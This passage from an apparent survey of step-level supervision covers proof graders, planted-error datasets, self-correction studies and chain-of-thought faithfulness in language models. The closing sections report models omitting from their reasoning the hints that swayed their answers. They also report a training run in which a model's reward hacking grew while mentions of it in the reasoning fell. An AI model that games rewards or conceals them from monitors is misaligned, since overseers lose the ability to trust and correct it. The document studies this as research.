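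The team then used the grader to train a model that writes proofs and grades its own work. The proof counts for 76% of the reward, and the self-assessment for 24%. If the proof is fatally flawed, the model earns 0.24 for accurately reporting the flaw and nothing for rating the proof perfect. This reward resembles scoring rules that encourage a model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing a fact.

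The grader needed new examples as the proofs improved, and experts took longer and longer to label them. Shao and colleagues automated the labeling as well.

1. The grader examines a proof many times.
2. Each time it reports a problem, the meta-verifier checks the report several times and accepts it if most of the checks agree.
3. If enough of the reports with the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score.
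4. If no reported problem holds up, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases go to an expert, or the team discards them.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labels. The finished model solved 5 of the 6 problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Experts checked these proofs, so the results don't depend on the grader's scores. Producing the proofs took a lot of computing, with 64 candidates per problem, 64 checks of each, and up to 16 rounds of revision.

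### Planting errors on purpose

Training or testing a critic requires knowing which errors it should find, and the simplest way to know is to insert them deliberately. Most of CriticGPT's training data came from contractors who added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. They tested each bug on an existing critic, which was supposed to miss it at least once in three attempts. Each contractor then ranked their own description of the bug alongside three critiques written by models.

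Contractors ranked critiques more reliably when they knew what the bug was. Two contractors usually agreed on whether a critique mentioned a particular bug, but they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when nobody had told them what was wrong with the code. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, probably because their reward model had learned from these inconsistent rankings.

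*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets of flawed solutions for testing critics in several fields. Only some of the errors are planted.

| Dataset | Where the errors come from | How people checked them |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA (math, science and finance) | GPT-4 added an error to an expert's solution | The researchers reviewed and revised each one |
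| GPQA Diamond Plus (graduate-level science) | GPT-4 drafted a misleading solution | Experts, most with doctorates, made most of them subtler |
| Python650 (programming) | GPT-4 added a bug to working code | Tests confirmed the bug, and programmers reviewed arguments about the code |
| Adversarial MedQA (medicine) | GPT-4's own mistakes | Two clinicians assessed each answer |
| CELS (law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban) | GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's own mistakes | At least two experts reviewed every sentence |

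For the science questions, the experts aimed for errors that could fool a non-expert with a calculator and time to search the internet. Such errors are harder to write for reasoning than for facts. An expert can plant a false date in seconds by changing 1989 to 1991, but writing a convincing argument for a wrong conclusion takes more thought.

Models that were about equally good at recognizing flawed solutions sometimes differed widely in how well they identified the error. GPT-4o, for example, did about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet at recognizing flawed science solutions, but much worse at identifying the errors in them. Testing only whether models recognize flawed solutions would not have revealed this difference.

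The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right verdict by bad reasoning. In one test, programmers read arguments about whether a piece of code worked. Their account of the flaw matched the reference 59.6% of the time when the argument's verdict was wrong, but 26.4% of the time when only the reasoning was wrong. Recchia and colleagues note that such reasoning flaws may be ambiguous even to experts. But Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in math.

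Natural errors are hard to label reliably because nobody planted them. The clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question and could look things up, yet on 97 of the 319 questions neither of them chose the answer in the key. In the surgical arguments, at least one of two reviewers objected to 1,077 sentences, but both objected to only 598.

Planted errors also have drawbacks, because they differ from the errors models tend to make. McAleese and colleagues found that planted bugs were more severe than natural ones and harder for people to catch, partly because a person had already noticed every natural bug in their sample. CriticGPT also learned to overlook kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Real bugs can be spread over many lines, while contractors tend to plant a bug in a single place.

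Most planted errors also lead to wrong answers. The science experts in *FindTheFlaws* were told to argue for a wrong choice, and only four of the 95 altered TheoremQA solutions still reached the right answer, by coincidence. A critic can do well on such data by solving the problem and comparing answers. To test whether a critic can judge reasoning, developers need to plant errors that leave the answer unchanged, as Sun and colleagues did. Developers can also have models plant errors in bulk, as some do to train models to repair their own mistakes.

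### Whether answers alone could be enough

Step labels are worth collecting only if a model couldn't learn the same thing from final answers. Jia and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, it could. Their argument resembles working out the price of each item from shopping receipts that show only the items and the total, which is possible with enough receipts for different combinations of items. In the same way, a model can learn how much each step contributed from many solutions with known total rewards.

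Suppose a developer has *n* solutions of *H* steps each, and uses them to estimate how well a new model would do. The error in that estimate is at most a constant times

*H*^(3/2) × √(*C* × log(|*R*|/δ) ÷ *n*)

Here |*R*| is the number of reward rules under consideration, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. *C* measures coverage and is large if the new model often takes steps that are rare in the data. To halve the error, the developer needs four times as many solutions. Doubling the number of steps makes the bound about 2.8 times as large, whereas under earlier analyses the error could grow exponentially with the length of the solution. Feedback on each step would improve the bound, but not exponentially.

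The difficult part of the proof is ruling out errors that cancel. If a shopper overestimates the price of milk and underestimates the price of bread by the same amount, every receipt with both will still add up, but receipts with milk and no bread will not. Likewise, if many solutions pass through the same point and then continue differently, a wrong estimate for the steps before that point will make some of the totals wrong.

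The theorem assumes that

- the developer collects all the solutions in advance,
- the data include the steps that the new model will take, often enough to keep *C* small,
- the true reward rule is one of those under consideration, and
- the reward for a solution is the sum of the rewards for its steps.

The last assumption matters most for reasoning errors. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the argument from decades is fully rewarded, and the method will correctly infer that this step earns a high reward. More data would only make that inference more certain. Jia and colleagues prove that final rewards are enough for learning to earn final rewards, which doesn't show that a model will learn valid reasoning from a reward that doesn't depend on it.

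Coverage is also a problem for language models. The proof needs different solutions to pass through the same points. But when a model writes one word at a time, a "point" is all the text so far, so two solutions that differ in their first word never share a point after that. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement then amounts to covering whole solutions, which they wanted to avoid.

By contrast, Liu and colleagues prove that credit for correct steps can greatly reduce the number of attempts a model needs on a hard problem with *H* steps, where very few paths lead to the right answer. A model that learns only from final answers needs at least about 2^*H*/*H* attempts, while one that also gets credit for the steps before its first error needs about *H*. For 30 steps, that is roughly 36 million attempts versus 30, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

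The two theorems don't conflict, because Jia and colleagues assume that data with good steps already exists, while Liu and colleagues count how long a model takes to find those steps by itself. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also considers a model that gathers its own data, and finds problems that are easy with feedback on each step but much harder with feedback only at the end. Reinforcement learning on hard problems is closer to the case where the model gathers its own data. But the result of Liu and colleagues assumes that the first error is always found correctly, and real process reward models often get it wrong.

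The grade-school math results of Uesato and colleagues fit Jia's theorem well. Their reward model was trained using only final answers and still learned to judge steps, on problems where bad steps rarely lead to right answers. Step labels should be more useful on problems where bad steps lead to right answers more often, and on problems where right answers are too rare for a model to learn much from them.

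### When the model knows more than the labeler

Every human label depends on the person who gave it being right. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations collected from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical calculation would take a world expert in the subject about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighboring field considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access and computing tools, got 49 of the 50 answers right at an average cost of under $3 each.

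The researchers at first marked several more of Astra's answers as wrong. When they went back to the specialists, they learned that the original solutions contained subtle errors. After the specialists corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every case. If the same specialists had been labeling steps, they might have marked some correct steps as wrong, and training would have taught the model their mistakes.

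Yeadon and colleagues had found faulty reference answers in physics too. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that expert re-grading exposed broken evaluations in leading physics benchmarks. Correcting an answer key takes much less work than correcting labels on every step. Chandra and colleagues graded only final answers, so their study doesn't show how often Astra's reasoning was sound. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, notes that a number matching the reference answer doesn't establish that the argument is valid.

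Weaker models' mistakes on the same problems show what a labeler would have to know. One problem required a calculation in four dimensions that a published paper had done in five. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used formulas from the paper that hold only in five dimensions. A labeler who looked up the formulas would find them printed exactly as the models had used them. To mark the step as wrong, the labeler would have to understand why the number of dimensions matters, and few physicists outside the specialty would.

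The specialists could still recognize their own errors when a different answer prompted them to recheck. People may therefore be able to judge a specific objection from a model long after they can no longer find the errors unaided, which is a reason to prefer written critiques to labels alone. But the specialists reexamined only the problems on which Astra had disagreed with them, so nobody would have caught a mistake that Astra and a specialist both made.

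## Teaching a model to correct itself

People and critics can point out a model's wrong steps during training, but a model in use usually has no such help. If it makes a mistake partway through a long solution, it has to detect and correct the mistake itself, or later steps will build on it.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake. The chance that a 100-step solution is right throughout is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation around and ask how long a task can be before the chance of a flawless run drops to a given level *s*. If each step is right with probability *p*, the number of steps is

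*H* = ln *s* ÷ ln *p*

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. With 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point therefore lets the model complete a task about ten times as long with the same reliability.

The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of being right, whatever came before it, and that the model never corrects an error. Sinha and colleagues use these assumptions only for illustration, because neither holds for real models. For example, errors can cluster. If one in ten 100-step solutions had ten errors and the rest had none, the average accuracy per step would still be 99%, but 90% of solutions would be flawless instead of 37%.

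Correcting errors matters as much as avoiding them. If a model is 99% accurate per step and fixes half of its errors before moving on, its effective accuracy rises to 99.5% per step, and its chance of producing a sound 100-step solution rises to 61%. If it fixes nine errors in ten, the chance is 90%.

### How one error leads to another

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. The models had to decide whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, or whether a series of flights connected two cities. Both models nearly always answered "yes" or "no" before working through the problem, then justified that answer even when it was wrong. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 was not prime and gave its factors as 13 and 745. When asked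 separately, it recognized that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

In new sessions, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its own false justifications as false, and GPT-4 recognized 87%. These errors were context-sensitive by the test that Hu and colleagues later used. The percentages may somewhat overstate the models' ability to detect errors, because every claim they checked was false, so a model that tended to answer "no" would have scored well.

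Telling the models to think step by step before answering eliminated errors on the senator questions and reduced error rates to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. Snowballing still occurred in about 95% of GPT-4's remaining failures, because an early mistake in the reasoning could have the same effect as a hasty "yes".

Sinha and colleagues studied the problem in longer tasks. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needed no outside knowledge or planning. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors.

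To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of errors. Even when the record had no errors, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. The team suggests that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the way it began, and a text full of errors is likely to contain more.

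Larger models were no less vulnerable to their earlier errors. Models that reasoned before answering were not affected, and they could complete many more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4.

This effect doesn't change the 37% figure, because a solution stops being flawless at its first error. It does make recovery less likely afterward.

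After making one false claim, a model is also more likely to make another. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) checked claims in long factual answers by Qwen3 models. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In a model with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. But the larger model was less likely to make an unsupported claim in either case. Its rate was 29% after a supported claim, compared with 74% for the smaller model, and works out to about 50% after an unsupported claim, compared with about 80%. Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable is therefore misleading.

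### Asking a model to check its work

The simplest remedy is to ask a model to review its answer and fix any mistakes. Jie Huang and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They found that models often changed right answers to wrong ones when given no outside hint of an error, according to *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026).

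In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) separated the parts of this task to see which one fails. Their method is called Thought-ICS.

1. The model writes its solution one step at a time, stopping after each step.
2. A check decides whether the final answer is right. If it is, the procedure ends.
3. If not, the model reads its numbered steps and names the first wrong one.
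4. The system deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from the last sound step. The procedure then returns to the check.

The team tried this with eight models of 3 to 120 billion parameters on tests of math, science and common sense. At first, the check compared the final answer with the answer key, so it showed that the model had made an error but not where. Accuracy was 20% to 40% higher than with an ordinary chain of thought.

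Not all of that gain came from self-correction. Writing one step at a time often raised accuracy before the model had corrected anything. The system also used the answer key to decide when to stop, so even blind retries would have produced some improvement. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say whether the models correct themselves or just benefit from well-organized retries.

However, a restart was two to four times as likely to succeed if the steps the model kept were all sound. Models restarted from such a point 60% to 80% of the time when they had written separate steps, but only 30% to 45% of the time with an ordinary chain of thought. Tyen's team had found that models could repair mistakes when given the location, and these models could often find it themselves. These percentages are approximate because they rely on three other models to locate the first error, and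 all three agreed in only 51% of cases.

Without the answer key, the model had to judge whether its own answer was right. The table shows the results of checking once and of checking nine times under three different rules.

| When the model tried a correction | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers left alone | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single check found an error | 68.3% | 66.9% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
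| Any of nine checks did | 94.6% | 30.9% | 21.4% | 8.1% |
| Most of nine did | 70.2% | 69.9% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| All nine did | 34.7% | 94.6% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

The last two columns are shares of different groups, so the net effect depends on how many answers the model got right at first. If it starts with 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones, a single check will spoil about 65 and fix about 25. At the same rates, a model that started with fewer than about 36% of its answers right would benefit. Self-review is therefore most likely to do harm where a model is already fairly good.

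Most of the damage occurred when the model flagged a problem with its answer but couldn't identify a wrong step, or when it was still flagging problems after the maximum number of attempts. Samanta and colleagues therefore had the system return to the first answer in both cases. With this safeguard, the method corrected slightly more answers than it made wrong, and it beat two earlier self-review methods on every model but the smallest.

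### Training on corrections

Developers can also train a model on solutions that contain a mistake followed by its correction. Zhang and colleagues suggested this in 2023, with examples that gave a wrong solution, an apology and then the right solution.

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues found two problems with imitating such examples. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) calls them distribution shift and behavior collapse. Distribution shift means that the errors in the examples are not the ones the model makes. Behavior collapse means that the model learns to repeat its first answer with little or no change. If most first answers are right, repeating them is safe because it never makes a right answer wrong.

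Their alternative, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, then tries again, and learns from its own attempts. The errors it practices on change as the model changes. Von Recum and colleagues cite SCoRe as a method that improved results on reasoning tasks. However, the model corrects itself in a second attempt, not partway through the first.

### Why planted errors were not enough

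Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, so in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested a method that needs less, borrowed from self-driving cars. A car trained only on perfect driving hasn't learned to return to the middle of its lane. Engineers can solve this by shifting the camera's position during training and teaching the car to steer back.

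The team used two tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, and three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained two versions of each model for each task. One learned only from correct solutions. For the other, 20% of the solutions had one to four planted errors, each followed by a correction:

1. a wrong step, such as 9872 + 86380 = 106252
2. the words "Ah! I made a mistake"
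3. the correct step, 9872 + 86380 = 96252

The model read the wrong step but was not trained to write it. It was trained only to write the admission and the correction.

This training improved accuracy by less than 5 percentage points on multiplication. On Sudoku, two of the models improved by roughly 10 points and the third did not improve.

To see why, the team gave the trained models partial solutions that ended in an error. Some errors were planted, and the others were natural errors made by the versions trained only on correct solutions. The table shows how often the models noticed each kind in three of the tests.

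| Model and task | Planted errors noticed | Natural errors noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Models sometimes flagged an error without fixing it, and in those cases they almost always repeated the same wrong step. On multiplication, Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of planted errors but only 40% of natural ones.

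The planted errors were realistic. Wu and colleagues had based them on mistakes that models make, such as forgetting to carry a digit. When they took 100 natural multiplication errors from each model and generated 10,000 planted errors for each, at least 95% of the natural errors appeared among them, digit for digit. The models also failed to notice errors in Sudoku, where anyone can check a move against the rules. So the cause wasn't simply that checking is as hard as solving, though that may be true of multiplication.

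Wu and colleagues conclude that the context of an error matters. A planted error is put at a random step, which the model would probably have gotten right, so the wrong number conflicts with what the model would have written. When the error is natural, the model's own calculation went wrong at that step, and calculating again is likely to give the same result, with no conflict. This would also explain why models repeated the step they had just rejected.

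The models were tiny and the tasks simple, so larger models might learn more from planted errors. The natural errors came from a twin of the tested model, and the twin's weak points may have differed slightly. The team also didn't train a model with reinforcement learning for comparison, so the experiment supports Kumar's diagnosis of distribution shift more than it supports the remedy.

### Learning from failed attempts

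A model can also be trained on its own errors without reinforcement learning. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Chen group that developed VeriLogic, had a model attempt 3,000 hard math problems eight times each. They cut off each failed attempt halfway, had the model continue from there five times, and kept the continuations that reached the right answer. They then trained the model to write these continuations, but not the flawed openings.

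They compared training on recoveries with training on the same number of ordinary correct solutions. On AIME 2025, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 30.0% before training, 34.7% after training on correct solutions and 37.5% after training on recoveries. The corresponding scores for a 14-billion-parameter model were 40.0%, 43.3% and 45.3%. Training on recoveries did better on all seven tests for both models.

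Individual differences, such as the lead of 2.8 points, are hard to interpret because scores varied by more than that in a further experiment. The smaller model, trained on only the first round of recovery data, scored 40.0% on AIME 2025 with 8,000 examples but 33.3% with 10,000. The recovery examples also came only from problems the model had failed at least once. These were probably harder than the problems used for the ordinary solutions, which may explain some of the benefit. Some of the half-finished attempts may also not have contained an error yet.

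Still, the contrast with Wu's experiment suggests that the source of the errors matters more than whether the training uses reinforcement learning. But Chen's models were also larger and had already learned to reason at length, so comparing the two experiments doesn't isolate the effect of where the errors came from.

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* trains a model in two stages. In the first, the model starts from correct reasoning steps and learns to prefer a correct next step to a wrong one. In the second, the last step it is given is wrong, and it learns to prefer a reply that flags and corrects the error over one that continues without doing so. A variant adds an explanation of the error, written by GPT-4o.

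Across seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the method raised accuracy by an average of 1.11 percentage points on a set of competition problems and 0.69 on grade-school problems. With GPT-4o's explanations, the gains were 1.36 and 0.87. The largest improvement on any test was on Chinese university entrance problems, where accuracy rose from 57.4% to 68.3%. A closely related method that trains only on choosing the next step reached 67.0% on the same problems, so most of that improvement came from making fewer errors rather than from correcting them.

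A model can detect an error without being able to correct it. In one problem, a custodian has five 8-hour days to clean 80 classrooms at 15 minutes each, and the model must find the percentage of that time spent cleaning. Before training, the model divided the 20 hours of cleaning by 8 and got 250%. It identified this result as impossible, then repeated the same calculation several times. After training, it also repeated the calculation once, but then divided by the hours in all five days and got 50%.

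Flagging more errors didn't make a model more accurate. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 49.9% and 54.6% of wrong steps when trained with two earlier self-correction methods, compared with 33.2% when trained with the two-stage method without explanations. Yet its accuracy on the competition problems was 48.5% and 48.7% with the earlier methods, compared with 51.0% with the two-stage method. The model had scored 50.4% before any of this training, so the earlier methods made it slightly worse. A model that often stops to correct itself can replace correct steps with wrong ones, much as Samanta's models did with right answers.

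### How well models recover from inserted errors

Researchers can measure self-correction directly by putting an error into a model's reasoning and letting it continue. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes between ignoring the error, correcting it, and following it. In one test, the inserted error was to conclude that A was to the right of C from the premises that A was to the left of B and B was to the left of C. Gemma-2-9B followed the error and gave the order as C, A, B.

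*Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) compared 13 models on grade-school math. For each type of change, each model completed partial solutions to 100 problems, both with and without the change. A calculation error was a wrong result, such as 42 + 14 = 54. A false opinion was a wrong equation attributed to the problem's author and placed after the correct one. The table shows how much each type of change raised or lowered accuracy, in percentage points.

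| Model | Calculation error | Changed units | False opinion | Skipped steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | −58 | −33 | −7 | −15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −56 | −11 | −7 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −35 | −7 | −17 | −3 |
| GPT 5.2 | −7 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1 | −2 | +1 | 0 |
| Average of all 13 | −18 | −9 | −3 | −2 |

Size helped most with calculation errors. Small models usually continued from the wrong number, while Gemini 3 Flash labeled it a typo and recalculated. False opinions did less damage, probably because the correct equation was still available. With 100 problems per type, differences of a few points mean little. The results for units are also hard to interpret because many questions didn't specify a unit, so an answer in seconds instead of minutes could be reasonable.

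Von Recum and colleagues ran a similar test on nine reasoning models, which they interrupted at five points in their own chains of thought. They inserted a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or other text, such as a paragraph from Wikipedia. A model passed if at least five of eight continuations reached the right answer. Most models recovered nearly every time without being warned. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was the weakest. Early errors did more harm than later ones.

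Recovery depended mainly on which model continued the disrupted solution. When QwQ-32B took over, it solved 97% to 99% of problems, whichever model had started the solution. The smallest model solved only 65% to 68%, even when QwQ-32B had started the solution.

This test also allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of error. Models recovered about equally well from wrong steps and false facts, but all nine wrote more extra text after a false fact. The smallest model's reasoning became 66% longer after a false fact and 32% longer after a wrong step. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the increases were 15% and 10%. The "facts" were general claims about numbers, which a model can test by working out an example, so this result may not apply to dates and names.

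Models often recovered after expressing doubt with phrases such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right". Normally, about 15% of the sentences in their reasoning expressed doubt. This share rose sharply after an insertion and returned to normal within about five sentences. When the researchers had another model rewrite the earlier reasoning in more assertive language without changing its content, the share fell to about 7%. The rewriting lowered accuracy more consistently than any of the inserted errors did. If raters reward confident wording and the model learns to write its reasoning in that style, self-correction might therefore become harder, though this study didn't test that.

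The high recovery rates probably overstate how well models correct themselves in practice. The researchers used only problems that every model had already solved, and a different model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, wrote the inserted errors. Wu's results suggest that models notice errors like these more easily than their own. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that larger models recovered from inserted irrelevant text no better than smaller ones, and sometimes worse. It also found that models had more trouble recognizing that a thought was unhelpful when it was incorrect than when it was irrelevant.

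### Self-checks on facts and on reasoning

A model that misremembers a date can look it up, but a model that rechecks its reasoning relies on the same ability that failed the first time. That may be why Wu's models kept repeating their wrong steps.

It is unfair to compare a fact-check that has outside help with a reasoning check that has none, because some reasoning can also be checked with outside tools, such as a calculator, a software test or Lean. And without search, a model that has learned the wrong year will keep confirming it. Disagreement among a model's repeated answers can signal an error, but this signal is weaker once the model has already made one. Chakrabarti found that it was 28% to 34% weaker for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a series.

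A reliable sign that an answer is wrong often lets a model correct a reasoning error by itself, but helps much less when the model is missing a fact. Samanta's models could go back over their steps and try a different one. A model that doesn't know Adam Kalai's birthday needs the date itself, and gains almost nothing from learning that it isn't July 3, because 364 other dates remain.

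## Checking that a correction has held

A developer can check a corrected fact by rephrasing the question, but no single answer can show that a way of reasoning has been corrected. If training has stopped a model from arguing by decades, the model should subtract the dates of any two events correctly, including pairs nobody has tried. Repeating the Moon landing question is a weak test, because the model may have memorized that the answer is 20.

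### Changing the question

A close variant of a question requires the same method but has different details. The table shows the answers a model would give if it subtracted the years, repeated the memorized answer, or argued from decades. Each question states the years, so a model can't fail because it doesn't know a fact.

| Question | Subtracts | Repeats the old answer | Argues from decades |
|---|---|---|---|
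| Original: from the Moon landing in 1969 to the opening of the Wall in 1989 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Close variant: from the Moon landing in 1969 to the launch of the Hubble telescope in 1990 | 21 | 20 | 30 |
| Altered premise: suppose the Wall had opened in 1993 | 24 | 20 | 30 |
| Missing premise: the Wall opened "sometime in the eighties" | Between 11 and 20 | 20 | 20 |

The model's answers to the original question and some variants don't show which of the three habits it used. From 1970 to 1990, for example, subtraction and the argument from decades both give 20. The developer therefore has to choose variants on which the old mistake leads to a different answer.

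Repeated testing can catch a mistake that the model now makes only some of the time. A model that still errs on 10% of tests has a 12% chance of passing 20 in a row, but only a 0.5% chance of passing 50.

Changing a premise tests whether the model uses the information in the question. The wording has to make clear that the change is hypothetical. If the question simply gives 1993 as the year the Berlin Wall opened, a model that answers 20 may be correcting the date, which developers want it to do in other contexts.

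A model can pass all these tests and still write invalid steps, just as flawed positives in training reach correct answers through invalid reasoning. The steps therefore also need to be checked, and Lean is the safest way to check them where it applies.

### Right once and right every time

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) combined variants with repeated attempts in a test of 544 easy questions, grouped in families of four closely related prompts. Models must, for example, count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, or name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The team wrote the original prompts and has published only about 20% of the test, so models are less likely to have memorized the answers.

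The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and they got at least one right answer in every family of question variants. But when a model had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family, the five averaged 85.8%, and the best of them reached 92.4%. For the least consistent of the 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time was 80.1 percentage points.

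Some of the drop occurs because the test is stricter. A model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, will get four attempts in a row right only 89% of the time. A lower consistency score therefore doesn't prove that the model solved some variants by recall. To show that, a developer would have to find that the model repeatedly failed the same variants.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining errors. The other 27% included errors in logic, arithmetic and following instructions. A model that miscounts mugs in a picture has misread the question, as the models did with diagrams in the Korean earth science exam. More reasoning time helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols.

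The test also makes models look less reliable than they are on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Those models were available in May and June 2026, and newer ones may fail on different questions. The results are good evidence that one right answer is a poor sign of reliability, but weaker evidence of how often current models reason badly.

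### Whether the written steps produce the answer

Grading a model's written steps is a weaker check if the model didn't use those steps to reach its answer. A developer could train the model to write a valid subtraction without changing the process that produced the answer.

TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale* describes a thought experiment by researchers at Bar-Ilan University. A person solving a problem at a blackboard loses their memory every ten seconds and can write down only one word before each loss. The words help them reach the solution but don't record the thinking done in between. A chain of thought could likewise help a model without describing its computation. *Position* (Biswas, 2025) objects to calling this text "reasoning traces" or "thinking traces" because the names suggest that it shows how the model works.

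Experiments have shown that models' written reasoning can omit things that affected their answers. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a test in which the company added hints to questions. TecnoAndroid reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

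A model can also write reasoning steps that have no effect on its answer, which is a different problem from leaving out a cause. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) brought this problem to a wider audience. The essay, as quoted in skybrian-links' *Is AI reasoning right for the wrong reasons?*, cites a study of leading open models on math questions, in which 30% to 60% of the steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answer.

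*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) scores each reasoning step by how much it affects the model's answer. It found that only a small subset of steps mattered, and that these were mixed in with "decorative" ones. According to the paper, the score is approximate, may miss some of a step's effects, and was tested mainly on math.

To find when a model settles on an answer, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured the probability it gave each possible answer at the end of each reasoning step. The leading answer typically changed for a while, then became stable and highly probable, often within a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Later steps did not change its probability. Stopping the models once the answer had stabilized shortened their reasoning by up to 55%, with a negligible effect on performance.

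In the Moon landing example, the model might settle on its answer when it writes "1989 − 1969 = 20" and then write two paragraphs rechecking it. The rechecking can be useful even if the answer stays the same, because it might have changed the answer if the subtraction had been wrong. When von Recum and colleagues interrupted models and inserted errors into their reasoning, the models often recovered.

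Models make some choices before they write anything. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's activations whether it would use a tool. In some cases the classifier predicted this with high confidence before the first word of reasoning. Altering the activations to push the model toward the opposite choice reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning that followed often justified the new choice. But whether to use a tool is a yes-or-no choice, and a model may be able to make it without the intermediate results that a long calculation needs.

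Wrong answers usually don't seem to be fixed in advance. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) tracked how the chance of a model's eventual answer changed from step to step. A wrong answer was fixed from the start in only 1% to 3% of responses from models without a thinking mode, and in 12.4% of responses from the one thinking model. In the thinking model, the chance of the wrong answer climbed gradually in 59% of cases and jumped suddenly in 24%. Sudden jumps were more common in the other models, at 48% to 56%. A developer can repair the step where a sudden jump happens, but a gradual climb may have no single faulty step.

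The same study suggests why the findings differ. When a prompt contained no hint, at least one reasoning step typically changed the chance of the answer by 10 percentage points or more, and the change lasted. With a hint, such as an expert's opinion that the answer was B, most responses had no such step. According to the study, written reasoning should matter more on hard problems than on easy ones, which a model may be able to solve without it. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, describes a Google DeepMind study that similarly found that a chain of thought is more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task.

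Developers should grade a model's reasoning steps on problems that it can't solve when told to answer immediately. On easier problems, a valid chain of thought is weak evidence that the model has stopped using a bad method, because it can reach the answer without writing out the steps.

Future models may also do more of their reasoning where nobody can read it. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model work outside the usual written sequence.

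### A penalty applied to the reasoning by accident

Training can also make a chain of thought less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for *reward hacking* was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is getting a high reward by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task.

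Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

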